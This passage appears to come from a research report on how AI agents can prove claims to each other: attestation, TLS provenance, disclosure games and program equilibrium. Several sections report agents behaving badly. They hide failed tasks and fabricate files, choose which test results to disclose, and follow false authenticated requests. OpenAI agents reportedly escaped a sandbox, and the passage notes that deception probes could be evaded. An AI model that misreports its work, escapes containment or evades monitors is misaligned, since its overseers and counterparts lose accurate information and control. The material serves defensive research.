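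4. The program includes a hash of the whole attestation when it computes the random challenges for the range proof.
5. The gateway checks the attestation's signature, measurement and nonce, recomputes the hash from step 3, and checks the proof using the hash from step 4.

If A swaps the commitment, the hash in step 3 no longer matches. If A swaps the attestation, the challenges change and the proof fails. The governance team signs the permitted measurement just as it signs the refund limit, so a compromised agent can't substitute its own prover.

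Gopalakrishna's tests replace the hardware with software that signs with a secret key anyone can work out. The tests therefore show that the steps fit together and that the gateway rejects a message when a step fails, but they are not evidence that the system is secure against someone who controls the machine.

Even with real hardware, the attestation would identify the program but not show that it received the right data. An enclave in Amazon's cloud, for example, has no network connection of its own and has to reach the database through the surrounding machine, which could supply a false order. Gopalakrishna proposes an encrypted connection from inside the enclave to the database, with the information used to recognise the genuine database included in the measured program. The surrounding machine could then delay or block the data but not alter it. He has specified this arrangement but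 not yet measured it.

### Proving what a website sent

A may need to prove to B what an outside service such as api.example.com returned about an order. Giving B a recording of the encrypted connection doesn't prove this. In TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, the client and the server encrypt and authenticate their data with shared secret keys. A has these keys, so it could have forged the server's replies.

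DECO, which Fan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, prevents this by dividing the client's keys between A and a verifier:

1. A and the verifier set up the connection together, and each holds only a share of the key that authenticates the data. The server sees an ordinary client.
2. A receives the encrypted reply and commits to it.
3. The verifier then gives A its share of the key.
4. A uses the complete key to check the reply and makes a zero-knowledge proof about its contents, such as that the amount is at most $200.

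A can't forge the reply before step 3 because it lacks part of the key, and it can't replace the reply afterwards because it has already committed to it. The website doesn't need to change anything.

TLSNotary, an open-source project, uses a similar division of keys and lets A reveal some parts of a reply while hiding others. B can act as the verifier, or a separate notary can do so and sign the result for B. A dishonest notary could help A invent a reply, so B must also trust the notary.

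Both methods show what a website sent, but that information may be wrong. An employee may have entered $120 instead of $12. The page may also contain text that A wrote, such as a customer comment that says "approved by alice". The predicate therefore has to specify the exact request and the field in the reply, not just require that certain words appear somewhere on the site.

Every chain of evidence eventually reaches a source that nobody has proved correct. Kang and Kim explain that a program can check whether a value follows from the recorded data, but not whether the record represents the world correctly. B can compare the database with the payment company's record of what the customer paid, but this helps only if the two records are independent. If the payment company copied its figure from the database, any mistake in that figure will appear in both records.

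### Claims that remain in ordinary language

Some claims are hard to express as predicates. Suppose A tells B that a supplier's contract allows cancellation without a fee. Whether this is true may depend on several clauses and on how one interprets them.

*Proof-Carrying Generation for Multi-Agent Systems* presents PCG-MAS, a system for such claims. It splits an answer into small claims and applies five checks to each.

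| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Integrity | The cited passages still have the same hashes |
| Replay | The system can produce an answer again from the same material |
| Drift | The new answer means the same as the original claim |
| Entailment | The claim follows from the cited passages, with no contradiction |
| Coverage | The passages address what the claim states, not just the same topic |

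A claim has to pass all five. The system then estimates r, the risk that it has accepted something false. It gives the answer if r is below 0.20, checks again if r is from 0.20 to 0.55, passes the question to a stronger verifier or a person if r is from 0.55 to 0.85, and refuses to answer if r is higher.

Although the system's output is called a certificate, it doesn't prove that the answer is true. Comparing hashes gives an exact result, but deciding whether a passage supports a sentence is a judgement about meaning. A risk estimate is reliable only for messages similar to those used to calibrate it. An attacker can write something quite different, so the estimate, unlike a soundness guarantee, doesn't cover every false message an attacker could devise.

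The threshold of 0.20 is also high for many purposes. If an answer contains ten claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. An answer with that estimated risk falls below the threshold and would go out without a second check.

Using several checks reduces the risk less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the checks for drift, entailment and coverage each miss 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of false claims get past all three. But if the same misleading passages cause all three to fail, 20% still get through.

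PCG-MAS can still help a person review an answer. It removes the cited passages one at a time and retests the claim each time, which identifies the passages the claim depends on. In the contract example, a lawyer could then read two clauses instead of 60 pages. B should mark the claim as judged rather than proven, and it shouldn't cancel an expensive contract based on this estimate alone.

### How far can formal guarantees reach into the physical world?

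Researchers disagree about whether proofs can provide strong guarantees once an AI system affects more than software. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed such guarantees in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

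Each part depends on one of the premises above. The verifier has to work correctly, the specification has to express what people mean by "safe", and the world model has to be accurate.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, so it can guarantee facts about a model of the world but not about the world itself. Engineers have good models of some simple systems, but many of the most serious threats from AI involve systems, such as human biology, that are too complex to model precisely. Nobody can measure the starting state of such a system in enough detail either.

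Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Defenders of the approach argue that a world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for everything engineers can't rule out. In the delivery example, a model in which each drive takes exactly 20 minutes will soon be wrong, but one that allows anything from 10 to 40 minutes can support a guarantee that holds on most days. That guarantee still fails if a bridge closes and the drive takes 90 minutes. Allowing for every possible delay would make it impossible to plan any deliveries.

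Kang and Kim explain why people want proofs despite these difficulties. A program is safe only if no input makes it do something forbidden. Testers can try only finitely many inputs, so passing the tests doesn't establish that a program is safe, and a single successful attack shows that it isn't. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities to escape from an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. A proof could cover all inputs. Kang and Kim add that even such a proof moves the remaining risk elsewhere instead of removing it.

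Dickson's objection has little force against a claim that the approval log contains a certain entry, because B can check the entry directly without a model of the physical world. The objection is much stronger when the claim is that a parcel has arrived. A signed record can show that the van's tracker reported the customer's address at 10:12, but the tracker may have been in another vehicle, or the driver may have left with the parcel.

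For such claims, the parties can at least write down what the proof doesn't establish. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) distinguishes between conditions that the parties prove, conditions that somebody takes responsibility for, and conditions whose failure the parties accept as a risk. A delivery company could prove that its schedule has no overlaps, make the courier responsible for keeping the tracker in the van, and accept that a few parcels will get lost. If a customer asks for a refund because a parcel never came, B shouldn't reject the request just because the tracker's record is valid.

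## Can a sender mislead when everything it says is proved?

A sender can mislead even when everything it says is proved, because it chooses which true claims to prove. Suppose the refund code has 40 tests and three of them fail. Agent A can run the other 37 by name and prove that they passed. Agent B may not notice that this is a much weaker claim than "every test passed".

A can also choose among runs of the same test. If a broken program passes one time in 20 because the test depends on timing, and A may run the test 20 times and attach only a pass, A has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting a pass to attach. If B would find a perfect record suspicious, A can include a failure. If another program passes 12 of 20 runs, A could send nine of the passes and one failure, which makes the program look 90% reliable.

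### When statements cost nothing and B can't check them

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much a receiver can learn from a sender with its own interests when the sender's statements are free to make and the receiver can't check them. They found that the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. The more the two parties' interests conflict, the less the receiver can learn.

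Suppose A's skill at some task is a number q, and B knows only that q is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. B wants to give A a share of the work equal to q, but A always wants 0.1 more than that. If B believed any exact figure A gave, A would overstate q by 0.1. But B can believe A about whether q is below or above 0.3. B gives A a share of 0.15 if A says "below" and 0.65 if A says "above", which are the middles of the two ranges. At q = 0.3, A wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both shares. If q is lower, A prefers 0.15, and if q is higher, A prefers 0.65, so A has no reason to lie.

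If A wanted at least 0.25 more than B wants to give, nothing it said would be informative. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof of the general result, but the theorem stands. It applies to any part of a message's text that has no evidence behind it.

### Why a sceptical receiver can force full disclosure

Evidence changes the situation because A can withhold it but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this line of research to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has data about a product. He can reveal the data, hide it or describe it vaguely, but he can't misreport it. The buyer knows that the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

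Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer's decision. He credits Grossman with essentially the same argument, now known as *unravelling*. Suppose A sells software of quality 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely, and can prove the quality for free. B pays its estimate of the quality.

| Qualities whose sellers stay silent | B's estimate when A is silent | Who would gain by proving their quality |
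|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

Once the better sellers prove their quality, B thinks worse of those that stay silent, which gives the next-best seller a reason to prove its quality too. In the end B treats silence as a sign of quality 1.

Milgrom's proof is shorter. Every seller can get B to estimate its quality correctly by proving it, so no seller accepts a lower estimate. B's estimates are right on average, so their average is 2.5, the same as the average true quality. Since no seller's estimate is below its true quality and the averages are equal, no seller's estimate can be above its true quality either.

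The argument depends on several assumptions:

- B knows what evidence A has, so B notices when some is missing. Milgrom points out that his buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- Proving the quality costs A nothing, including in privacy.
- A always wants a higher estimate, and B knows this.
- B thinks about why A is silent instead of ignoring the silence.

Unravelling is also incomplete if the buyer can take in only some of the data. Milgrom found that the salesman can then report just the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose A has three test scores, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and can report only one. If A reports a 0.9, B should expect the other two to average 0.45 and all three to average 0.6. A naive receiver would take 0.9 as typical. Ghosh's protocol,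 PCM, allows at most eight claims per message and 16 records per claim, so even an honest A often has to select what to report.

### When B doesn't know whether evidence exists

Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify how much data a salesman has, but didn't pursue it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a bad forecast from one who has none. Likewise, when a message contains no test record, B can't tell whether the tests failed or nobody ran them.

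Suppose A's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and A has evidence of it with probability p. If A has evidence, it stays silent when the quality is below some threshold t. A silent sender is then one of two kinds:

- With probability 1 − p, it has no evidence, and its average quality is 1/2.
- With probability p·t, it is hiding evidence, and its average quality is t/2.

B's estimate of a silent sender's quality is therefore

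((1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2) / ((1 − p) + p·t).

A sender whose quality is exactly t must gain nothing from either choice, so this estimate has to equal t. Multiplying out gives

p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0.

For p = 1/2, t is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. In general t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p.

| Chance that A has evidence (p) | Share of senders with evidence who hide it (t) |
|---|---|
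| 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 3% |

Even if 99% of senders have evidence, 9% of those still gain by hiding it. This lowers the rating of honest senders who have no evidence. When half of senders have evidence (p = 1/2), those without it have an average quality of 0.5, but B rates them at 0.41. Those hiding evidence get the same rating, though their average quality is 0.21. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows something similar for a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. A seller who knows that quality is low stays silent, and is mistaken for one whose test was inconclusive.

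Disclosure costs have a similar effect. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) uses them to explain why managers reveal only part of what they know. Suppose every sender has evidence, but revealing it costs c. A sender at the threshold t is indifferent between disclosing, which yields t − c, and staying silent, which yields t/2, so t = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, senders below 0.2 stay silent, and B can't tell whether a silent sender's quality is 0.01 or 0.19. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), B also doesn't know how high the cost is, and this uncertainty can lead senders to disclose bad news systematically.

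A receiver can't be suspicious about something it has never thought of. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) analyses cases in which a sender gains by not raising a possibility. If B doesn't know that refund code can have a separate security test, it won't wonder why A didn't mention one.

Selective disclosure can get worse along a chain of agents. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) models agents who each pass verifiable signals to a successor and benefit when that successor is more optimistic. As messages become more likely to get through, the agents become more selective, and in the limit they conceal all but the most favourable signals. Reliable communication between agents therefore doesn't ensure that the last one gets balanced information.

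### Requiring claims in the message format

B can at least prevent A from leaving out a subject entirely. In PCM, the agreed message format can list the types of claim a request must contain. Suppose the refund tests have failed and everything else in A's message is in order. B's checker then gives these results:

| What A does | Format doesn't require a test claim | Format requires one | Format requires one, strict mode |
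|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the tests passed and attaches the failed run | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Claims that the tests passed and attaches nothing | Flag | Flag | Reject |
| Doesn't mention the tests | Accept | Flag | Reject |

A does best by saying nothing about the tests if there is no requirement. Even with a requirement, A does better by omitting the evidence than by attaching a record that contradicts A, unless B uses strict mode.

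Strict mode removes PCM's protection for honest senders who lack evidence. If alice approved a refund by telephone and no system recorded the approval, the checker would reject a request that the company wants to pay. Required claims reveal little private information if the governance team asks only for facts that B needs. But they can't cover everything, and A's choice among several valid messages can convey information that the checker does not detect.

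### Asking for complete records

A complete record puts the receiver closest to the position of Milgrom's buyer, who can check that the salesman has left nothing out. The whole-session evidence planned for PCM is meant to provide this, and would add about 1 KB for each later record.

The larger drawback is the loss of privacy, because B would receive every record from the cited event onwards, not just those that support a claim. If A also reveals the arguments of a call, B has them permanently in a signed message. Honest agents may also look bad, because a normal session can include several failed attempts before a fix. B needs a rule for these failures, such as ignoring any that came before the final version of the code.

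A summary can often replace the full record. The test runner could sign a single entry stating that it ran all 40 tests on this version of the code and that all passed. If the individual results are confidential, A could commit to all of them and prove in zero knowledge that none is a failure. Someone other than A still has to confirm that the set is complete, because otherwise A could commit to only the 37 passing results.

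### Fixing the test before the result

B can decide in advance which test will count, which prevents A from choosing among results. B names the test, the version of the code and the number of runs, and the executor follows that plan. The broken program that passes one time in 20 then has a 5% chance of being accepted instead of 64%.

Having A register its own plan in the log isn't enough, because A could register 20 plans and cite only the one that worked. B should either issue the plan itself or see every plan A registered for this code.

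The plan reveals little beyond what B intends to check, but it makes bad luck more harmful to honest senders. If a working program passes 95% of the time, a single run rejects it one time in 20. B can reduce this risk by requiring at least two passes in exactly three runs. If the runs are independent, B then accepts the working program 99.3% of the time and the broken one only 0.7% of the time. B must also set this rule beforehand, because an agent that can ask for another run after each failure will eventually get two passes.

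### Treating missing proof as information

B can also draw conclusions when a request arrives without evidence, but how much it learns depends on how often honest senders have evidence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are false and all 20 lack evidence.

| Honest requests with evidence | Honest requests without it | Share of requests without evidence that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98 | 17% |
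| 99% | About 10 | 67% |

In the first case, refusing every request that lacks evidence would turn away 98 honest customers to stop 20 false requests. B would do better to ask for the missing record or have an employee review the request. As more systems keep records, missing evidence becomes a better sign that a request is false, but the few honest senders who still have none also come under more suspicion.

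This kind of scepticism can also reduce privacy. Milgrom observes that a buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard may infer that it doesn't exceed it by much. Suppose the receiver prefers smaller refunds and A can prove any true limit. The receiver would then take "at most $200" to mean nearly $200. If the refund were $120, A would therefore prove "at most $120", which reveals the amount even though the proof is zero-knowledge. This is another reason for the company to fix the limit itself. If the company offers no finer proof, the receiver can't infer anything from A's silence about a lower limit.

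### Do language-model agents disclose selectively?

Experiments show that language-model agents leave out unfavourable facts, though not always as strategically as the theory assumes. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models on tasks that their environment made impossible to complete as asked. The agents typically concealed the failure. Some guessed a result or used a different source without reporting it, and some fabricated files. Prompts meant to prevent this helped only a little. Many of the agents' reports were false, not just selective, so requiring evidence would catch part of the problem.

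In the Chameleon game, every player but one knows a secret word and has to show that they know it without giving it away. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found that models playing this game revealed so much that the remaining player could work out the word. So an agent may disclose confidential facts in one setting and hide a failed test in another.

*Verification Required* (2026) introduces a test that is closer to the messages between A and B. In its game, MixTalk, one model sends another some claims that nobody can check and some that the receiver can check with tools. Checking uses resources and may give the wrong answer. The sender can disclose everything, hide several qualities by staying silent, or do something in between. Five leading models have played the game. It doesn't use PCM or cryptographic proofs, so it can't show how agents would respond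 to an exact checker.

More disclosure doesn't always lead to better results. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) found that full information reduced the gains GPT-6 Sol achieved in simulated trades but increased those of GPT-6 Luna. When Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 bargained with full information, they made more balanced offers but reached less balanced outcomes. The unravelling argument depends on B using the information well, and these models sometimes didn't.

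A sender can also choose true statements that suggest a false conclusion. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that this works on language-model agents. A checker that tests each statement separately would accept all of them.

### Does one verified claim make the whole message more convincing?

Suppose A proves that a test command succeeded and adds, without evidence, that the customer is reliable. B's model might be more likely to accept the second statement because the first is marked as verified. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated this effect. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has the nearest design, with false facts included both alone and together with verified passages. But the passages also lengthen the agents' input, so this comparison doesn't isolate the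 effect of the mark. A direct test would show a model the same unsupported sentence next to the same claim, with that claim marked "verified" in only one version.

In related experiments, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, gave agents messages that called for a protected action, such as a payment. Each message appeared twice, once when its claim was true and once when it was false, and the agent could not tell which. When the claim was false, adding authenticated delegation made Claude Sonnet 5 choose the action 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and Nemotron 3 Super 33 to 38 points more often. The increases for true claims were similar, so the agents relied more on the messages without getting better at judging them.

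But the effect depends on the cue and the model. In a separate test, a verified identity without delegated authority lowered the rate at which Nemotron chose the action on a false claim from 50% to zero. It didn't change the rate for Claude, which stayed at zero, or for Llama 4 Maverick, which stayed at 98.3%.

Trust labels can also change a model's conclusion when they should affect only its confidence. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026), swapping the trust labels on pieces of evidence changed between 3.8% and 22.6% of the verdicts of several Qwen3 models, and between 15.8% and 50% of those of another model, Veri-R1. Many of the changes were switches to or from "not enough information", which is a reasonable verdict when sources are weak.

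B can't fix this just by marking unsupported text as unverified. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that agents responded to how confidently their stored memories were phrased and ignored an "unverified" tag. When explicitly told not to trust a memory, they refused to decide even when the memory was correct. Leaving text unlabeled is also risky. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that models often treat unlabeled text much as they treat text marked as verified. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), agents sometimes questioned a wrong tool result in their reasoning but still passed it on without a warning. Prompting them to verify results helped, but reliability labels helped only partly.

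B's payment program should therefore read the checker's results directly instead of relying on B's model to follow the labels. When Zhu and colleagues attached invalid proofs, Nemotron and Llama still requested the protected action in more than half of the trials, but an ordinary program that checked the proofs blocked every request.

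## Can an agent prove what it intends?

An agent can't prove its intentions by attaching evidence to a message, because an agent with different intentions could send the same message with the same evidence. But the agent may be able to prove how its program behaves, and the receiver can limit what the agent is able to do. Either makes the agent's intentions matter less.

### When sincerity was part of the standard

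In the 1990s, researchers tried to build sincerity into the languages that software agents use. One attempt came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an association of companies and universities that published a library of message types such as "inform", "request" and "propose".

FIPA (2002) defines "inform" by the sender's state of mind. When agent i informs agent j of a statement φ, the standard requires that

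- i believes φ
- i intends j to believe φ as well
- i does not already believe that j knows anything about whether φ is true.

The formal precondition is

Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ).

Here Bᵢφ means that i believes φ, Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j thinks one is more likely but isn't sure. The intended effect is that j believes φ, written Bⱼφ.

If A informs B that the refund tests passed while believing that they failed, A violates the FIPA standard, but B cannot detect this. Under the standard, B can conclude from the message that A believes the statement. Whether B should believe it too depends on how far B trusts A's sincerity and reliability, and the standard leaves that judgment to B.

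An agent that "agrees" to do something informs the other agent that it intends to do it. This definition of a promise covers the agent's intention at that moment and doesn't oblige the agent to carry it out.

Beliefs also determine how agents pass messages on. Suppose A asks B to inform C that the tests passed. In the strong form of this request, B must believe that the tests passed before it informs C. In the weak form, B informs C only that A wants C to be informed. The weak form resembles Ghosh's recommendation to label unproven claims as asserted by the sender.

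### Why nobody could test for sincerity

In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) asked whether an independent observer could determine if an agent was using such a language correctly. If so, he called the language's semantics *verifiable*.

It is easy to check that a message has the right format, but much harder to check that the sender believes the message, as Wooldridge (1999) explains in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*. The rule that the sender must believe φ is a specification for the sender's program. An observer would therefore need the program and would have to prove that it meets the specification whenever it sends a message. The observer would also need to know which states of the program count as believing φ.

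Outside observers usually don't have an agent's program, and in 1999 even the program's author didn't have a rule for identifying beliefs in it. Suppose A's program sets a variable called tests_passed to 1, which one might interpret as A believing that the tests passed. If a programmer renames the variable x17, the program does exactly what it did before, but the supposed belief is no longer visible.

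Wooldridge proposed replacing belief with a kind of knowledge that depends only on the states of programs. An agent's state consists of its position in its program and the contents of its memory. The agent *knows* φ if φ is true in every possible state of the whole system in which the agent has its current state.

Suppose A's program sets v to 1 only when the approval service reports that alice approved the refund, and the service never makes a mistake. Whenever v is 1, alice has approved, so A knows it. If an email can also set v to 1, v can be 1 when alice hasn't approved. A's own state is the same in both cases, so A doesn't know whether she approved, and a program that informs B of her approval breaks the rule. Prompt injection creates the same problem when a forged email and a real approval leave the same text in an agent's memory.

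This definition is stricter than FIPA's, because an agent can believe something false but can't know it. It also makes verification possible, at least for small programs like the one in Wooldridge's example. But the verifier needs every agent's program, since together the programs determine which situations are possible. Nobody can carry out this analysis for language models, and as Nieves and colleagues note, these models have no explicit record of beliefs to examine instead.

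Newer languages still define messages by beliefs that an observer cannot see. *µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) defines a language with four message types for devices with little memory and power. Its "tell" requires the sender to believe the statement, but the proof that the language can reproduce FIPA conversations compares only the messages that an observer can see, so a sincere "tell" and an insincere one look identical. In the paper's model, receivers add whatever they are told to their own beliefs, and agents may crash but never cheat.

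### Public commitments instead of beliefs

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, argued in 1998 that agent languages should rely on public commitments. Someone who wins an auction owes the price even if they never meant to pay. Similarly, a message could create an obligation regardless of what the sender was thinking.

In Singh's approach, each role in a group carries commitments. A seller might have to answer requests for prices, quote the same price to every buyer within a certain period, and honour a quote if the buyer accepts it in time. A buyer might have to make sure its payments go through. Observers can test whether agents keep these commitments by looking at what the agents send and do, so companies don't have to reveal their programs.

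Signatures make commitments more useful. If a seller signs an offer of $50 that is valid until noon and then signs a refusal at 11:00, the buyer can prove the breach to anyone who has the seller's public key. A statement of fact can also be a commitment. If agent A commits to the truth of its statement "the tests passed", it is in breach whenever the tests failed, even if it made an honest mistake.

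The main limitation of this approach is that B learns nothing about A's beliefs or plans. For example, a seller that quotes everyone the same misleading price can keep all its commitments. B also discovers a breach only after it happens, which may be too late if a payment can't be reversed. And some breaches are visible only to an observer who has seen enough messages. A buyer who sees one quote can't tell whether another buyer got a better one.

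### Two senders that look alike

FIPA's difficulty is one case of a more general problem. Agent A could have two versions. One wants to help customers. The other works for a fraudster and plans to make 50 correct refund requests, followed by a false one. When the 50th request arrives, B wants to know which version sent it.

1. Up to this point, both versions have sent the same messages with the same evidence.
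2. B's checker sees only the messages and the evidence.
3. The checker must therefore treat the two versions alike, so it can't tell their aims apart.

Adding randomness to the checker doesn't help. Suppose we want a sound and complete checker for the predicate "A means well". It should accept the honest version with probability at least 1 − ε and the fraudulent one with probability at most ε. Because both versions supply the same input, the two probabilities are equal, so

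1 − ε ≤ ε, and therefore ε ≥ 1/2.

Such a checker is no better than a coin toss, and stronger cryptography can't improve it. The result also follows from Wooldridge's definition of knowledge. B knows that A means well only if A means well in every situation that B can't distinguish from the actual one. In one of those situations A works for the fraudster, so B can't know that A means well.

The first premise is plausible because a fraudster can run the honest agent's program until it wants to cheat. This imitation may cost the fraudster nothing if it only has to submit fifty correct refund requests, but requiring a large deposit that it would lose if caught could make the plan unprofitable.

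A good record can still be informative, because some dishonest senders cheat early. Suppose 1% of senders are fraudulent and half of those send an incorrect request within their first 50. Then about 0.5% of the senders with 50 correct requests are fraudulent. If none of the fraudulent senders has cheated yet, the figure stays at 1% however many correct requests B has seen.

The same reasoning applies to sincerity. An agent that wrote "passed" while believing that the tests had failed can attach the same genuine record as a sincere agent. B can't tell the two apart from messages and evidence alone, so it needs either to see something else or to make the difference unimportant.

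### Agents that read each other's code

B would have more evidence of A's intentions if A shared its source code. Game theorists have studied this using the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B run delivery vans for different companies, and each can carry a parcel for the other. Carrying one costs $1 and saves the other company $3. Each cell of the table gives A's gain, then B's.

| | B carries A's parcel | B refuses |
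|---|---|---|
| A carries B's parcel | $2, $2 | −$1, $3 |
| A refuses | $3, −$1 | $0, $0 |

Whatever B does, A is $1 better off if it refuses, and the same goes for B. If both reason this way, both get nothing, although they could have gained $2 each.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed what happens if each side submits a program that can read the other's program before it decides. One such program is "If the other program is identical to this one, carry the parcel. Otherwise, refuse." If both sides submit it, each gains $2. If A submits anything else, B's program refuses, and A gains at most $0. Neither side can do better by switching, so Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*.

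Comparing the texts is fragile, because a single extra space stops both programs from cooperating. Mihály Bárász and colleagues found a more flexible method in 2014. Their program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. Two such programs can cooperate even if their texts are completely different.

Let a mean "A carries B's parcel" and b mean "B carries A's parcel". A's program makes a true exactly when b has a proof, and B's makes b true exactly when a has a proof. Both statements can be proved with the help of Löb's theorem, even though each program seems to be waiting for the other. The theorem, a result from mathematical logic, states that if a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S.

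1. Let S be the statement "a and b".
2. Suppose S has a proof. Then a has a proof, and so does b.
3. Since a has a proof, B's program carries A's parcel. Since b has a proof, A's program carries B's parcel. S is therefore true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 prove that if S has a proof, then S is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, S has a proof. Both programs find it, and both carry the parcel.

If B instead submits a program that always refuses, no proof of b exists, assuming the formal system is consistent. A's program then refuses too, so A keeps its $1. A real program can't search forever, but Andrew Critch later proved that this kind of cooperation still works if the limit on the search is high enough.

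This avoids the argument about the two senders because B sees more than messages. If a fraudster's program contains a line that makes a false request after 50 correct ones, B can find that line. B learns only what the program will do, but it doesn't need to know what the program "wants".

### What is missing for neural networks

In the parcel example, the predicate concerns one decision by a short program. If A is a language-model agent, B would need proof that A will never request a refund that alice didn't approve, whatever emails A reads. That condition is easy to state, but nobody yet knows how to prove it for a model with billions of weights.

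To compare programs, as in Tennenholtz's example, two agents could check that they use the same published weights. But an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on everything it has read, so the same model may serve a customer in one agent and a fraudster in another. Comparing all this text as well would almost always reveal a difference, since the agents work for different companies and receive different messages.

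B would also need assurance that the program it examined is the one running. A's operator could show B a harmless program and run a different one, or replace the harmless program after B has read it. Attested hardware and proofs of which model ran address this part of the problem, but they don't prove how the program will behave.

Operators may also be unwilling to reveal their weights and prompts. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a hidden program meets a condition, but someone would first have to prove that the program meets it.

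It is much easier to prove something about a small program that stands between the model and the outside world. If this program provably blocks every refund request that lacks a valid approval, that guarantee holds for any model behind it.

### Agents that bind themselves

Agents can also give up the freedom to act on their aims. *Lean-Verified Handshake* (Ondras, ICML 2026) applies this idea to agents that can't read each other's code. All the agents act through a program called a wrapper, which binds them to the choices they declare.

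The theorem covers *stag hunts*, games in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate but risky if they might not. Suppose two companies' agents can each commit a van to a joint route. If both commit, each gains $4. If only one commits, its van runs half empty and it gains $0, while the other gains $3 from customers it no longer has to compete for. If neither commits, each gains $2. An agent that thinks the other is equally likely to commit or stay out expects $2 from committing and $2.50 from staying out. So both may stay out, although both would prefer the joint route.

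A simple wrapper could solve this by sending out the vans only if both agents have committed.

| A declares | B declares | A's gain without the wrapper | A's gain with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | Commit | $4 | $4 |
| Commit | Stay out | $0 | $2 |
| Stay out | Commit | $3 | $2 |
| Stay out | Stay out | $2 | $2 |

With the wrapper, committing is never worse for A than staying out, and it is better if B commits. Game theorists call this *weak dominance*. Ondras proves this property in Lean for his own wrapper and for every two-player stag hunt. He also extends the result to larger groups whose members all cooperate or all defect.

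He also shows that mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome for which no other outcome is better for everyone. In the table, it is also stable for both agents to declare that they will stay out, since neither gains by changing its declaration alone. To avoid that outcome, the agents have to reject a choice that can only hurt them, which a language model may fail to do.

The theorem depends on two conditions outside the game. Every agent must act through the wrapper, so the guarantee is lost if one can send out its van without using it. The wrapper also relies on an *oracle*, a source of information that must report correctly. Ondras states this requirement formally and gives one example of an oracle that meets it and one that doesn't. He also confirms that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. That check can rule out a hidden mathematical assumption, but it can't show that an oracle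 in a real system is reliable.

Attested hardware and digital credentials could connect the theorem to real agents, but Ondras only sketches how. Even a finished version would only hold an agent to the choice it declared in one game. It wouldn't show whether the agent wanted to cooperate, and the agent's aims could matter again in the next game.

### Signs of deception inside a model

Whoever runs a model can also inspect its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing text. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a simple formula, a *linear probe*, to detect deception from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies in their tests, including some in which the model concealed insider trading. The researchers still judged it too weak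 to be a robust defence.

Later in 2025, a benchmark called Liars' Bench tested detection methods on more than 70,000 honest and dishonest replies from four models. The methods consistently missed some kinds of lies, especially when a reader couldn't tell from the conversation alone that the model was lying.

Such results are statistical evidence. Suppose one message in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of honest messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it flags 95 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. An unflagged message has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being deceptive. The probe is useful for deciding which messages a person should review, but these figures apply only to messages like those in the test. A dishonest operator could train its model to avoid setting off the probe.

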